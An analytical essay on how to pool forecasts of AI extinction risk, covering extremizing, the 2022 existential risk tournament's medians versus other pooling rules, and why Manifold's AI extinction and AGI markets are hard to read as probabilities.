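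A decision maker usually doesn't know how much evidence the experts share. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2022), Neyman and Roughgarden look for the safest rule in that situation, assuming roughly that each additional piece of evidence is worth less than the one before. They score each rule by the share of the possible improvement over the prior that it is guaranteed to capture, where 100% means doing as well as somebody who knew all the evidence. With two experts, averaging guarantees 71%, and extremizing the average away from a known prior guarantees 76%. With seven experts, the figures are 25% and 31%. The best extremizing factor approaches $\sqrt3$, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows.

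The guarantee requires a known prior. Without one, no method does much better than plain averaging. The guarantee also becomes very weak for large panels, because no fixed factor suits both experts who share all their evidence and experts whose evidence is fully independent. For 100 experts, no fixed factor can guarantee more than 4% of the possible improvement in both cases.

The factor of 1.73 applies to probabilities, not to log-odds. With a prior of 0.1%, it raises a pooled forecast of 3% to 5.1%, while the same factor applied to log-odds raises it to 28%. Extremizing the 3% away from 50% instead of the prior gives a negative probability on the probability scale. Anyone extremizing a small risk therefore has to choose a scale, a factor and a reference point, and each choice can change the answer by a factor of several.

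### Forecasters who have read the same reports

AI forecasters read many of the same reports, so the appropriate extremizing factor is probably close to 1. The shared reading also changes the reference point from which extremizing moves the pooled forecast. Suppose the reports shift everyone's log-odds from $\ell_0$ to $\ell_0+s$ before anyone adds private evidence. If the person pooling the forecasts has also read the reports, the right reference is $\ell_0+s$, the log-odds that the reports justify on their own. If those log-odds correspond to a probability of 3% and the pooled forecast is also 3%, extremizing has no effect, whatever the factor.

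But AI forecasters disagree about what the evidence justifies. The partial information model assumes that people differ only because they have used different information, and that each draws the correct conclusion from it. If one person gives 0.01% and another 30% after reading the same arguments, the gap more likely reflects how convincing they find those arguments, or what they believed beforehand. Extremizing treats that gap as a sign that they have separate evidence to combine, when they may have little.

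Some forecasters do have separate evidence. For example, a chip engineer may know how fast computing power can grow, and a biologist may know how hard it is to make a pathogen. Moderate extremizing would make sense for a question that depends on both kinds of knowledge if the two had not already shared what they know.

### Tests on Metaculus questions

Metaculus provides a test outside the project's tournament. One comparison of ways to combine forecasts covered about 850 of its resolved yes-or-no questions, half of which had at least 78 forecasters. Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who favours extremizing, ran part of the analysis, and a sceptic ran the rest. The Metaculus Prediction, which extremizes, scored best overall, but it had begun to underperform on more recent questions. Over the whole set, the geometric mean of odds beat the median, which beat the mean.

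The first version of simple extremizing scored slightly worse than the unextremized geometric mean of odds. Sevilla then tried a milder factor of 1.5, which beat every other method on the recent questions. The sceptic objected that some factor will always look good in hindsight unless the crowd is perfectly calibrated. By one measure, Metaculus forecasters were 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% underconfident afterwards, so a factor that fitted the early years would have been too strong later.

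The fairer test is to fit the factor on the latest 100 questions and apply it to the ones that follow. Over about 200 questions, this method beat the median and the geometric mean of odds by too little to matter. Sevilla gave it about a 70% chance of beating the plain geometric mean over the next 100 questions. In a later essay, *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, he also acknowledges that being free to choose the factor is a reason for scepticism. Metaculus forecasters can usually see the crowd's forecast before they enter their own, which adds to the overlap in their information and may be one reason extremizing gained so little.

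### Near-term AI questions and extinction

Extremizing is reasonable to test on AI questions that resolve within a year or two. Their outcomes are known soon enough for a platform to estimate the factor from the same forecasters' earlier AI questions and set the reference point at the rate at which such questions resolve yes. The reference point can determine whether extremizing raises or lowers a forecast. If 30% of similar questions resolve yes, a pooled forecast of 40% should rise to 45% with a factor of 1.5, but extremizing away from 50% would lower it to 35%.

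The evidence so far does not support a large extremizing factor. The Metaculus Prediction's results on AI questions were mixed and do not isolate the effect of extremizing. Forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress. Extremizing pushes probabilities away from 50%, so it makes that error worse whenever forecasters give a low probability to an advance that then happens. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave an average probability of roughly 10% to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Extremizing by a factor of 2 turns a 10% forecast into 1.2%.

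There is one respectable argument for lowering the pooled probability of extinction. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) points out that random errors push an average towards 50%, because probabilities cannot go below zero or above one. Someone whose considered view is 0.1% can easily give a number five points too high, but not five points too low. Psychologists have also found that people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events, and averaging does not remove a bias that most people share. If extinction forecasts suffer from these errors, the mean is too high even when no forecaster has private evidence.

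However, the first effect does not apply to the median, which many published AI risk estimates use, and arguably not to the average of log-odds either. Correcting for the second effect would require data on how people judge events with a probability of around 1% or less, but the project's factor of 2 comes from ordinary political questions. A panel that pools extinction forecasts therefore has better grounds for publishing the pooled forecast without extremizing it, alongside the spread of individual forecasts. If the panel does extremize, readers need the factor, the scale and the reference point to recover the original pooled forecast.

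## The 2022 existential risk tournament and its medians

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and other threats. Besides forecasting AI progress, which they underestimated, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The institute also released the anonymized individual forecasts, so anyone can combine them by a method other than the median.

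### How the tournament worked

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages of the tournament. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated the questions again and submitted new individual forecasts. People typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions. Teams wrote summaries of their members' arguments, and the institute paid prizes for good ones. For questions about years after 2030, it also rewarded people who predicted the other participants' forecasts well.

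Each participant kept a personal forecast and did not have to agree with their team. The institute then pooled the forecasts by taking the median of each group. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the medians for two outcomes, extinction and catastrophe. Extinction meant that AI had reduced the world population below 5,000, and catastrophe meant that AI had killed more than 10% of humanity within five years.

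| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The strict definition of extinction lowered the forecasts. Several teams argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in jungle villages and on remote islands, and one noted that there are about ten thousand uncontacted people alone. The median superforecaster therefore put the probability of catastrophe at more than five times that of extinction, which was 0.38%. Quoting 0.38% as the chance that AI goes terribly wrong understates what these forecasters believed.

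Few participants changed their minds during four months of debate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Some participants blamed the format. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback from a dozen mostly anonymous users, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning.

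The best way to pool the forecasts depends on why the two sides kept disagreeing. If they understood each other's evidence and still disagreed, they probably held rival theories of what advanced AI will do, and there is a good case for the linear pool. If they were mostly defending what they already thought, the extreme forecasts contain less information and the case for averaging them in is weaker. I suspect both happened, and the tournament data can't separate them.

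### The same forecasts under other rules

Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, calculated what several rules give for all participants together. He first turned each person's probability of extinction by 2100, *R*, into the constant annual risk *r* that would produce it over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100:

$$r=1-(1-R)^{1/78}.$$

He then pooled the annual risks. The mean was 22 times the geometric mean, which is nearly equal to the geometric mean of odds at such small probabilities.

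| Rule | Annual risk of AI extinction | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.120% | between 3.5% and 8.9% |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.0055% | about 0.46% |

The conversion in the last column is exact only for the median. Converting totals into annual risks keeps the forecasters in the same order, so the median forecaster is the same on both scales, and 0.0129% a year is equivalent to 1.0% by 2100. The conversion is not exact for the mean, because high forecasts have more influence on an average of annual risks than on an average of totals. The highest forecaster's annual risk of 3.19%, equivalent to 92% by 2100, is about 250 times the median annual risk but only 92 times the median total.

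Running the annual mean of 0.120% back through the formula gives 8.9%, which is therefore too high and can serve only as an upper limit on the mean forecast for 2100. No forecaster put the annual risk above 3.19%, and at or below that level a forecast for 2100 is always at least 28.8 times the annual figure, so the mean forecast for 2100 was at least 3.5%. The same kind of reasoning gives a geometric mean of odds of about 0.46%, with upper and lower limits close together because most forecasts were small.

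For total risk, the scale that readers care about, the mean is between 7 and 20 times the geometric mean of odds. Part of Grilo's 22-fold range comes from averaging yearly risks instead. The median has an advantage here because switching between yearly and total risk does not change it.

Grilo also had to leave out seven of the 163 forecasts, six of them from superforecasters, because they were exactly zero. A single zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero, and no evidence could justify treating extinction by AI as impossible. But leaving out the zeros raises the pooled risk, because it removes the most sceptical forecasters. Replacing each zero with one in a million would lower the pooled risk by 2100 from 0.46% to about 0.32%. Replacing each with one in 100 billion, the lowest forecast above zero, would lower it to about 0.2%.

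Seven people gave forecasts of zero, probably meaning "negligible", and the way an analyst treats those zeros can more than halve the geometric mean of odds. The median barely changes, because including the zeros moves it only three or four places down a ranking of 163 people.

### What the median leaves out

Individual forecasts, converted to risk by 2100, ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to about 37% at the 95th. The eight highest forecasts were all at least 37%. If the other 148 people who gave a number above zero had all said zero, those eight would still have produced a mean of 1.9%, nearly twice the median of the whole group.

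If everyone above the 1% median had said exactly 1%, the median would still have been 1%, but the mean would have been at most 1% instead of at least 3.5%. More than two thirds of the mean therefore comes from how far the more worried half's forecasts exceeded 1%, which does not affect the median.

The median of 1% for all participants also hides the split between the groups. It lies between the typical superforecaster's estimate and the typical AI expert's, and it would be the same if everybody had agreed on 1%. It also depends on how many people from each group took part, and superforecasters made up more than half of those who answered. Comments under the institute's announcement point out that 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out. They also question how the institute found the experts, about 42% of whom had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters.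 With fewer dropouts, the experts would have pulled the combined median higher, and with fewer effective altruists among them, they might have pulled it up less. The institute avoided some of these problems by publishing a separate median for each group.

The median within a group is less stable than is often assumed. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters answered a further survey, and Hadshar recalculated the tournament medians for those people only. Their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, compared with 0.38% for all 88. Removing ten people can move the median by at most five places in the ranking, but here it lowered the estimate by about 40%. Among AI experts, reducing the group from 29 people to 21 lowered the median from 3% to 2%.

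The later survey also shows why a set of medians shouldn't be read as one person's opinion. Superforecasters gave a median of 13% for AGI by 2070, and a median of 1% for extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. Multiplying the two gives 0.13%, but their overall median for extinction was 0.225%. Someone who held all three estimates would have to think that more than 40% of the risk came from futures without AGI by 2070. That is possible, perhaps because they expected AGI in 2080, but more likely the three medians came from three different people and few participants held all of them.

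Confidence intervals around a median are easy to misread. As one commenter explained under the announcement, the interval describes uncertainty about what the median person in a group would say. It narrows when many people round to the same number, however widely the other forecasts vary. The institute's 95% intervals for extinction risk from all causes had upper ends only two to five times their lower ends, but the forecasts ran from about one in 100,000 at the 5th percentile to 49% at the 95th.

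### Typos, careless answers and trolls

The usual argument for the median is that some answers are mistakes or jokes. A person may type 10 when they mean 0.10, rush through the last questions, or enter 99% without meaning it. When most answers are tiny, one such entry can dominate the mean.

On the tournament's question about extinction by 2030, one superforecaster first answered 21.9%. Averaged over 88 people, that forecast alone adds about 0.25 percentage points to the mean, roughly 2,500 times the group's final median of 0.0001%. Whether the answer was a slip or a sincere belief, a mean that depends so heavily on one person is a poor summary of the rest, so I think the median is clearly the better choice here.

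For 2100 the defence is much weaker. If the true mean was 1%, it would take five mistaken or mischievous entries to raise it to at least 3.5%, even if all five gave the highest forecast in the data. That is a lot for a group the institute had recruited, who spent dozens of hours on the questions and could revise their answers several times. The AI experts' forecasts don't look like errors either. Typos tend to produce a few stray points, but apart from two extremely low forecasts, the 29 experts were spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty. Those two forecasts pull down a geometric mean of odds and barely affect the linear pool.

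According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *xpt-lib*, the package of data and code behind the results, the platform sometimes recorded parts of one forecast as arriving a few seconds apart, and the correction for this excluded a handful of valid forecasts. The fault concerned the timing of entries and gives no reason to distrust the high numbers.

People have also defended such numbers at length elsewhere. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants, all specialists, put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. This definition of catastrophe was broader than extinction, but the 20% was a deliberate estimate rather than a typing error.

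Mistakes that most people share are a bigger worry, and a median doesn't correct them. The institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median answer was 5% when the question used percentages, and 1 in 30 million when it used odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. These changes to the question moved the median by a factor of 1.5 million, far more than any choice of pooling rule did in this tournament.

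The tournament's forecasters answered in percentages. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected the effect to be smaller for them, since experts had mostly formed a view beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems right, but the effect could still be large. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, concedes in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the numbers could be too high or too low.

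### What the resolved questions showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had known outcomes, and four of these concerned AI. Three were about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group gave to what happened.

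| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold was 2035, ten years too late. The four questions all concern one technology and are not independent tests, because a single unexpected advance in language models could explain all the misses. The experts still did better on every question.

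Both groups expected green technology to advance much faster than it did, so their errors were not a general bias towards caution. Their median forecasts for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity were $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations.

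Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy over individual forecasters by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between the 50th and 84th percentiles. Individual forecasters had failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the existing trend. The median showed weak signs of beating the first and none of beating the second. Many of the questions favored these formulas because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

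It may seem odd that a method can beat nearly everyone who supplied its inputs and still lose to a ruler laid along a graph. Suppose each forecaster's error is the sum of a shared part *b*, the same for everybody, and a personal part with variance $\sigma^2$ that is as likely to be positive as negative. An individual's expected squared error is then $b^2+\sigma^2$. If the personal errors follow a normal distribution, the median of *n* forecasters has an expected squared error of about

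$$b^2+\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

If the shared error *b* and the standard deviation of individual errors $\sigma$ both equal 1, the median of 88 forecasts has an expected squared error of 1.02, compared with 2 for a single forecast. Pooling removes nearly half the error, and the whole reduction comes from individual errors. A trend line with half the shared error would have a squared error of 0.25 and easily beat the median.

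A median date is too late whenever more than half of the group's dates are too late, however accurate the others are. The median's resistance to outliers can even hurt in such a case. A few people expected an early Olympiad gold, but a forecast of 2025 moved the median no more than a forecast of 2034 did. An average of probabilities would have given their confidence some weight, although it would still have been far too low.

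Other evidence suggests that the bias on AI was not limited to this tournament. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, and the actual scores fell far into the upper tail of their forecasts. By the second year the machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still guessed too low. This suggests that feedback can reduce the bias, at least for people close to the subject. The tournament's participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so they had no chance to correct their forecasts in this way.

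To test whether the people who did best on the resolved questions gave different estimates of extinction risk, the institute sorted participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their median long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The more accurate people tended to give lower risks only among members of the public. The experts most worried about AI and those least worried had also made very similar short-term forecasts. The results give no grounds for moving the published figure towards 0.38% or towards 3%. They also leave open whether the shared error on AI progress carries over to AI risk. People who underestimate how fast AI improves would normally underestimate the danger too, but many of the sceptics' arguments concerned how hard it is to kill everyone, and test scores don't bear on those.

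The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but a no would favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 to one, which is almost no evidence about which group was right.

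## Manifold's AI extinction markets

Manifold is a prediction market website where people bet a play currency called mana. According to Manifold's FAQ, anyone can create a market on any question, and the creator later decides how it resolved. New users get 1,000 mana free. A hundred mana costs about a dollar, but nobody can turn mana back into cash. (Some markets paid cash prizes for a while, until Manifold returned to play money only in March 2025.)

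Many of the site's markets are about whether AI will wipe out humanity by a given year. Two of them cover the same event, extinction by AI before 2030. A user, Martin Randall, created one as an ordinary market. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks extinction is very likely, created the other to resolve "N/A" in 2027, which cancels all bets before anyone knows the answer. According to *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, Yudkowsky's market stood at 13% in early 2025 and Randall's at 5%. The two already differed in September 2024, when a list beside an unrelated market, Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, showed Yudkowsky's at 12% and Randall's at 7%.

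The two markets may have different audiences, since people who share Yudkowsky's views are more likely to find his. But neither price is a simple average of beliefs, because of how Manifold sets prices and how extinction affects payouts.

### How an automated market maker works

On an ordinary exchange, a bettor needs somebody to take the other side. A market on extinction by 2100 may have few visitors, so Manifold also uses an automated market maker, a formula that sets a price at which anyone can bet at any time. Manifold matches new bets first with any limit orders, which are users' standing offers to bet at a stated price, and then with the automated market maker.

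The classic formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule, devised by the economist Robin Hanson. The market maker sells YES shares and NO shares, and each share pays 1 mana if its side is right. If it has sold $q_Y$ YES shares and $q_N$ NO shares, the cost function is

$$C(q_Y,q_N)=b\ln\left(e^{q_Y/b}+e^{q_N/b}\right).$$

A trader pays the amount by which their purchase raises *C*. The price $\pi$ of the next YES share is the rate at which *C* rises with $q_Y$:

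$$\pi=\frac{e^{q_Y/b}}{e^{q_Y/b}+e^{q_N/b}},\qquad \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}=\frac{q_Y-q_N}{b}.$$

The number *b* sets the liquidity. Buying *b* YES shares raises the log-odds of the price by 1, so a larger *b* makes the price take more money to move.

Moving the price up from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_1$ costs $b\ln\frac{1-\pi_0}{1-\pi_1}$. If the event happens, the trader's profit is $b\ln(\pi_1/\pi_0)$, which is $b$ times the improvement in logarithmic score from replacing the forecast $\pi_0$ with $\pi_1$. A trader with enough money therefore maximizes their expected profit by moving the price to their own probability for the event.

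The market's creator pays for this incentive. If the price starts at 50%, the market maker's total loss to traders is $b\ln(2p)$, where $p$ is the final price of the winning side. Since $p$ cannot exceed 1, the loss is at most $b\ln 2$, or about 69 mana when $b$ is 100.

Manifold has long used a different formula, based on a product. Its pool holds *y* YES shares and *n* NO shares. When somebody spends *m* mana on YES, the market maker converts the money into *m* shares of each kind, adds them to the pool, and then hands over YES shares until

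$$y^{s}\,n^{1-s}$$

is back at its previous value. The exponent *s* depends on the probability at which the market opened. The price of YES is $sn/(sn+(1-s)y)$. For a market that opens at 50%, *s* is one half, so the product *yn* stays constant and the price is simply $n/(n+y)$.

### Why a low price is easier to raise than to lower

The table shows what it costs, in mana, to push the price of an unlikely event from 1% up to 5% and back down. Hanson's formula uses *b* = 100, and Manifold's uses a pool that opened with 100 shares of each kind.

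| | Hanson's rule | Manifold's product formula |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of raising the price from 1% to 5% | 4.1 | 12.9 |
| Payout if the event happens | 165 | 572 |
| Cost of lowering it from 5% to 1% | 161 | 559 |
| Profit if the event does not happen | 4.1 | 12.9 |
| Return on lowering the price | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Largest possible loss for the market maker | 69 | 100 |

A trader who thinks the price should be 5% has to spend 4 mana to raise it from 1%, while a trader who thinks it should be 1% has to spend 161 mana to move it back. The two moves are the same size in log-odds, but at low prices NO shares cost far more than YES shares.

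A 2.6% return is excellent if the market closes next week, but on a question about 2100, a sceptic can nearly always find a better use for the mana. Sceptics who want a return of at least 5% will stop selling when the price falls to 4.8%, however sure they are that the event won't happen.

One enthusiast can therefore keep the price of a thinly traded long-range market too high. A newcomer's free 1,000 mana would pay for about 240 pushes from 1% to 5% under Hanson's rule. To undo them all, sceptics would have to tie up about 39,000 mana until the market resolved, for a total profit of 1,000. Limit orders don't remove this asymmetry, because a sceptic who offers to bet NO whenever the price reaches 5% must put up 19 mana for every mana the enthusiast spends.

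*Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted* describes how little money can move a new market. In 2023, traders were betting on whether a major public statement about AI risk would appear within days. Most saw no evidence that it would and had lowered the price to 10%. On the first day only one user was buying YES, and bets of around 300 mana, or $3, visibly raised the price. Other traders kept pushing it back down, which was worth doing because they expected to be paid in ten days. The statement did appear, so the lone buyer was right. A price that depends on one person can still be informative, but an outsider can't tell whether it is.

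Sceptics have to wait much longer for a payoff in the extinction markets. In early 2025, the markets on extinction by AI before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all stood at 12% or 13%. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* interprets this as a belief that the danger is low after 2060. More likely, hardly anybody was trying to make the prices consistent. Betting NO on the 2150 market at 13% returns about 15% over 125 years, or roughly 0.1% a year. The user who created these markets had also opened others for 2200, 2300 and so on up to the year 3000, which attracted few trades.

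### The AGI date markets

Manifold's markets on when AGI will arrive use the same price formula but have shorter horizons, and their winners can expect to be alive to collect. One series has a separate market for each year. In April 2025, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* listed a 25% chance of AGI before 2028, 50% before 2029, 58% before 2030 and 61% before 2031. These prices imply a 25% chance that AGI arrives during 2028, but only 8% during 2029 and 3% during 2030. Few people are likely to have held that view. Each year's market has its own liquidity pool and traders, and nothing forces the prices to form a sensible curve.

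By May 2026 the price for "before 2028" had fallen to 15%. Manifold showed 305 traders, about 150,000 mana in total bets, and liquidity of about 1,100 mana. If the pool is that size and opened at 50%, and no limit orders are in the way, then a bet of 173 mana, less than $2, would raise the price to 25%. Betting it back down to 15% would take about 713 mana and return 24% by the start of 2028 if AGI had not arrived. That is a good bet for a sceptic, so the spike probably would not last.

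The rules are a bigger problem for these markets. The original text loosely defined AGI as an AI that can understand, learn and apply its intelligence to a wide variety of problems, much as a person can. On 2 November 2025 a moderator tied the market to another market on the specific year of AGI. If that market resolves no, this one does too. If it resolves yes, "we dig into the nitty gritty." The change somewhat altered the terms of the bet for people who already held shares.

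Other Manifold markets give different dates. One, "AGI When?", resolves to the year in which an AI can pass a demanding Turing test. Its rules appear on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, and Manifold uses the market for the large clock on its AI page. *Forecasting AGI* reported that Manifold gave about an even chance of AGI before 2028, twice the April 2025 price in the yearly series. Later, The Information reported that Manifold traders considered AGI equally likely before and after 2036. Anyone who quotes "Manifold's AGI date" is therefore relying on a particular definition of AGI, whether or not they know it.

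### The missing payout

Traders who bet on extinction can never collect winnings, because their YES shares are worth nothing if humanity survives and nobody is left to collect if it dies out. This is true whether they bet real money or mana.

Even someone who expects extinction does better by betting against it. Suppose a trader puts the probability of extinction at *q* and has one mana that would otherwise sit idle. If humanity survives, the idle mana is still worth 1, while the same mana spent on NO shares at a YES price of $\pi$ is worth $1/(1-\pi)$, which is more. If humanity goes extinct, both are worthless. Buying NO is therefore better at any YES price above zero, for any *q* below 1. A trader at 90% and a trader at 0.01% have the same reason to buy NO, and if everyone acted on it, the price would go to zero regardless of what they believed.

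YES shares have some value in a few unusual cases. A Manifold market on extinction from any cause before 2030 counts only biological humans, and its creator, "jack", noted that YES bettors could collect if everybody had uploaded their minds to computers by then. Someone has also opened a market on whether an AI that wipes out humanity would resolve the relevant markets correctly. A trader can also profit by buying YES at 5% and selling at 8% if opinion shifts, but only if someone else is willing to buy a share that will never pay its owner anything useful.

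### What a price of 5% can mean

Traders who hold YES cannot collect if humanity goes extinct, which pushes the price down, but the poor return on NO stops sceptics from pushing it to zero. If traders cared only about profit, the price would settle where the return on NO matched what they could earn elsewhere, whatever they believed about AI.

In January 2025, Manifold's *Public opinion, late 2025* listed extinction by AI before 2030 at 4%. Betting NO at that price returned about 0.8% a year. Traders who wanted a decent profit would have stopped betting NO at a much higher price, so many of those who pushed the price down to 4% probably did so just because they thought the previous price was too high.

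That supports the usual reply to the missing-payout argument, which is that people who bet play money are mostly stating their opinions. Nobody's savings depend on the result, and many users treat their balance as a score. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, a list of such questions, called them "mana-weighted polls". The markets' creators also defend the prices the way a survey respondent would. On the market for extinction from any cause, jack did not consider expected profit when he argued that a high number was plausible. He multiplied five Metaculus forecasts, from the arrival of weak AGI to the chance that a 95% fall in population ends in extinction, and got 3.6%. He thought that correlations between the steps made the real risk higher.

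As a poll, the market is unusual because respondents choose themselves and their influence grows with the mana they spend. Much of that mana comes from earlier bets on elections or sport, so the price is partly weighted by track record on subjects that have little to do with AI. Sceptics also have to spend far more mana to influence the price, 161 against 4 in the example above.

The order in which people trade also affects the price. Suppose the five forecasters from the opening example, at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%, visit a market that stands at 1% under Hanson's rule with *b* = 100. Each will spend up to 10 mana to move the price towards their own forecast. If the person at 30% comes first, they raise the price to 10.4%, and the other four together lower it only to 7.0%. If the five arrive from lowest to highest, the price ends at 14.0%. The forecasts and budgets are the same in both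 cases, and the median forecast is 1%.

The market on extinction from any cause also traded below a market on extinction by AI alone, which is impossible if both prices are probabilities. This did not surprise jack, who thought that people overrate specific disasters and that the incentives that make other markets accurate make extinction markets less accurate.

A price of 5% shows that some users are worried enough to spend mana on the question and that others haven't found it worthwhile to push the price lower. The typical trader's probability could be higher or lower than 5%. A sharp price move is worth noticing only if many people traded, since one person can cause it in a thin market.

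### Loans and interest

Manifold has tried to make long-range bets less costly by lending traders mana against their open positions. For years, the basic loan gave traders 1% of their remaining stake each day, interest-free. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues that this hardly helps. In its example, a fair 100-mana bet that pays out in a week is worth −6.8 mana without loans and −6.6 with them to a trader who values mana tomorrow at 99% of mana today. If Manifold paid 1% interest a day instead, the bet would be worth −0.07 mana.

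The example understates how much loans can help an extinction market, because it covers only one week, in which the trader gets back 7% of the stake. Over three years, loans return nearly all of it. Without loans, a trader who is sure that humanity will survive and wants a 5% annual return would find it worthwhile to bet NO on a three-year market only if the price is above 13.6%. With the daily 1% loan, that threshold falls to about 1.5%. For a market that closes in 74 years, loans lower the threshold from 97% to about 33%. Loans can therefore nearly remove the problem for 2030, but not for 2100.

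This calculation assumes that borrowing on one market does not reduce how much a trader can borrow on others. Under the April 2026 rules, a free user's total loans cannot exceed the value of their holdings after subtracting loans, and their loans on any single market cannot exceed 5% of that value. Markets with ten or fewer traders don't qualify for loans, which excludes some of the extinction markets where sceptics are most needed. For example, *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* had nine traders in May 2026.

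Manifold's January announcement, *New financial system* (2026), introduced paid loans on top of the free ones and 5% annual interest on open positions. The company soon withdrew the interest, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect it. Under the announcement, one trader who had reached the borrowing limit wrote that he had no mana left to bet on a three-year market offering a return of more than 5%. He had already raised his minimum profit for a bet from 1.8% to 4%. Another said that a total cap without interest pushes people towards short-term markets, where the same loan earns its profit sooner. These complaints come from a few active users, but they are plausible, since traders with limited loans can reuse them sooner in short-term markets.

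### Liquidity subsidies

Anyone can add mana to a market's pool, which makes the price harder to move. Manifold's *What is the liquidity pool?* explains that some users used to subsidise a market, place their own bet and then withdraw the subsidy to make their profits look better. Manifold now keeps the mana in the pool until the market resolves and adds new subsidies slowly, at random times.

A subsidy makes it more expensive for a lone enthusiast to raise the price. With *b* = 1,000 instead of 100, moving it from 1% to 5% costs 41 mana instead of 4. But moving it back costs 1,609 mana, and the return is still 2.6%, so a sceptic who ignored the small market because of its poor return has no more reason to enter the large one.

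Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100* is a set of questions on whether AI will cut the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Each question assumes some earlier event, such as an AI catastrophe followed by an insufficient response. In May 2026, the set appeared to have about 4,000 mana of liquidity and two traders, which suggests that liquidity alone does not attract traders.

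### Questions that can pay out

Yudkowsky's N/A market is meant to solve the missing payout by letting traders profit from price changes. If worry about AI grows before 2027, someone who bought YES early can sell at a gain. But the final settlement does not depend on whether humanity survives, so traders only have to guess what later traders will pay, and the market has no mechanism for moving a price of 13% towards the true risk.

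Manifold's current rules weaken the idea further. Only moderators and staff can now resolve a market N/A, and doing so takes back any profit traders made by selling beforehand, so they would gain only the temporary use of that mana. Manifold's *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060, what will have contributed* has a related design. It resolves N/A early and then resolves again in 2060. Traders can use their stakes elsewhere in the decades between, but winners must still survive until 2060 to collect.

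Other creators made markets on AI disasters that would leave survivors instead of on extinction. Scrooge McDuck, in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, wrote that extinction markets "trade more like opinion polls" and offered markets on whether an AI disaster would kill at least 1,000 people, 10,000 people and so on. The sizes of plagues and wars roughly follow a power law, meaning that larger events are rarer in a regular way, so prices for smaller AI disasters might show how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises. A reader of Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* wanted such markets to replace the extinction ones.

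The approach depends on AI disasters following that pattern, which the people most worried about AI deny. On Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, a comment apparently by Yudkowsky objects that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. By this argument, the market can pay out only in the narrow range of disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people but leave Manifold running, so its 5% price is a poor measure of extinction risk. These markets were also thinly traded. In early 2025 the price for at least 10,000 deaths before 2029 was 56%, higher than the 55% for at least 1,000 deaths.

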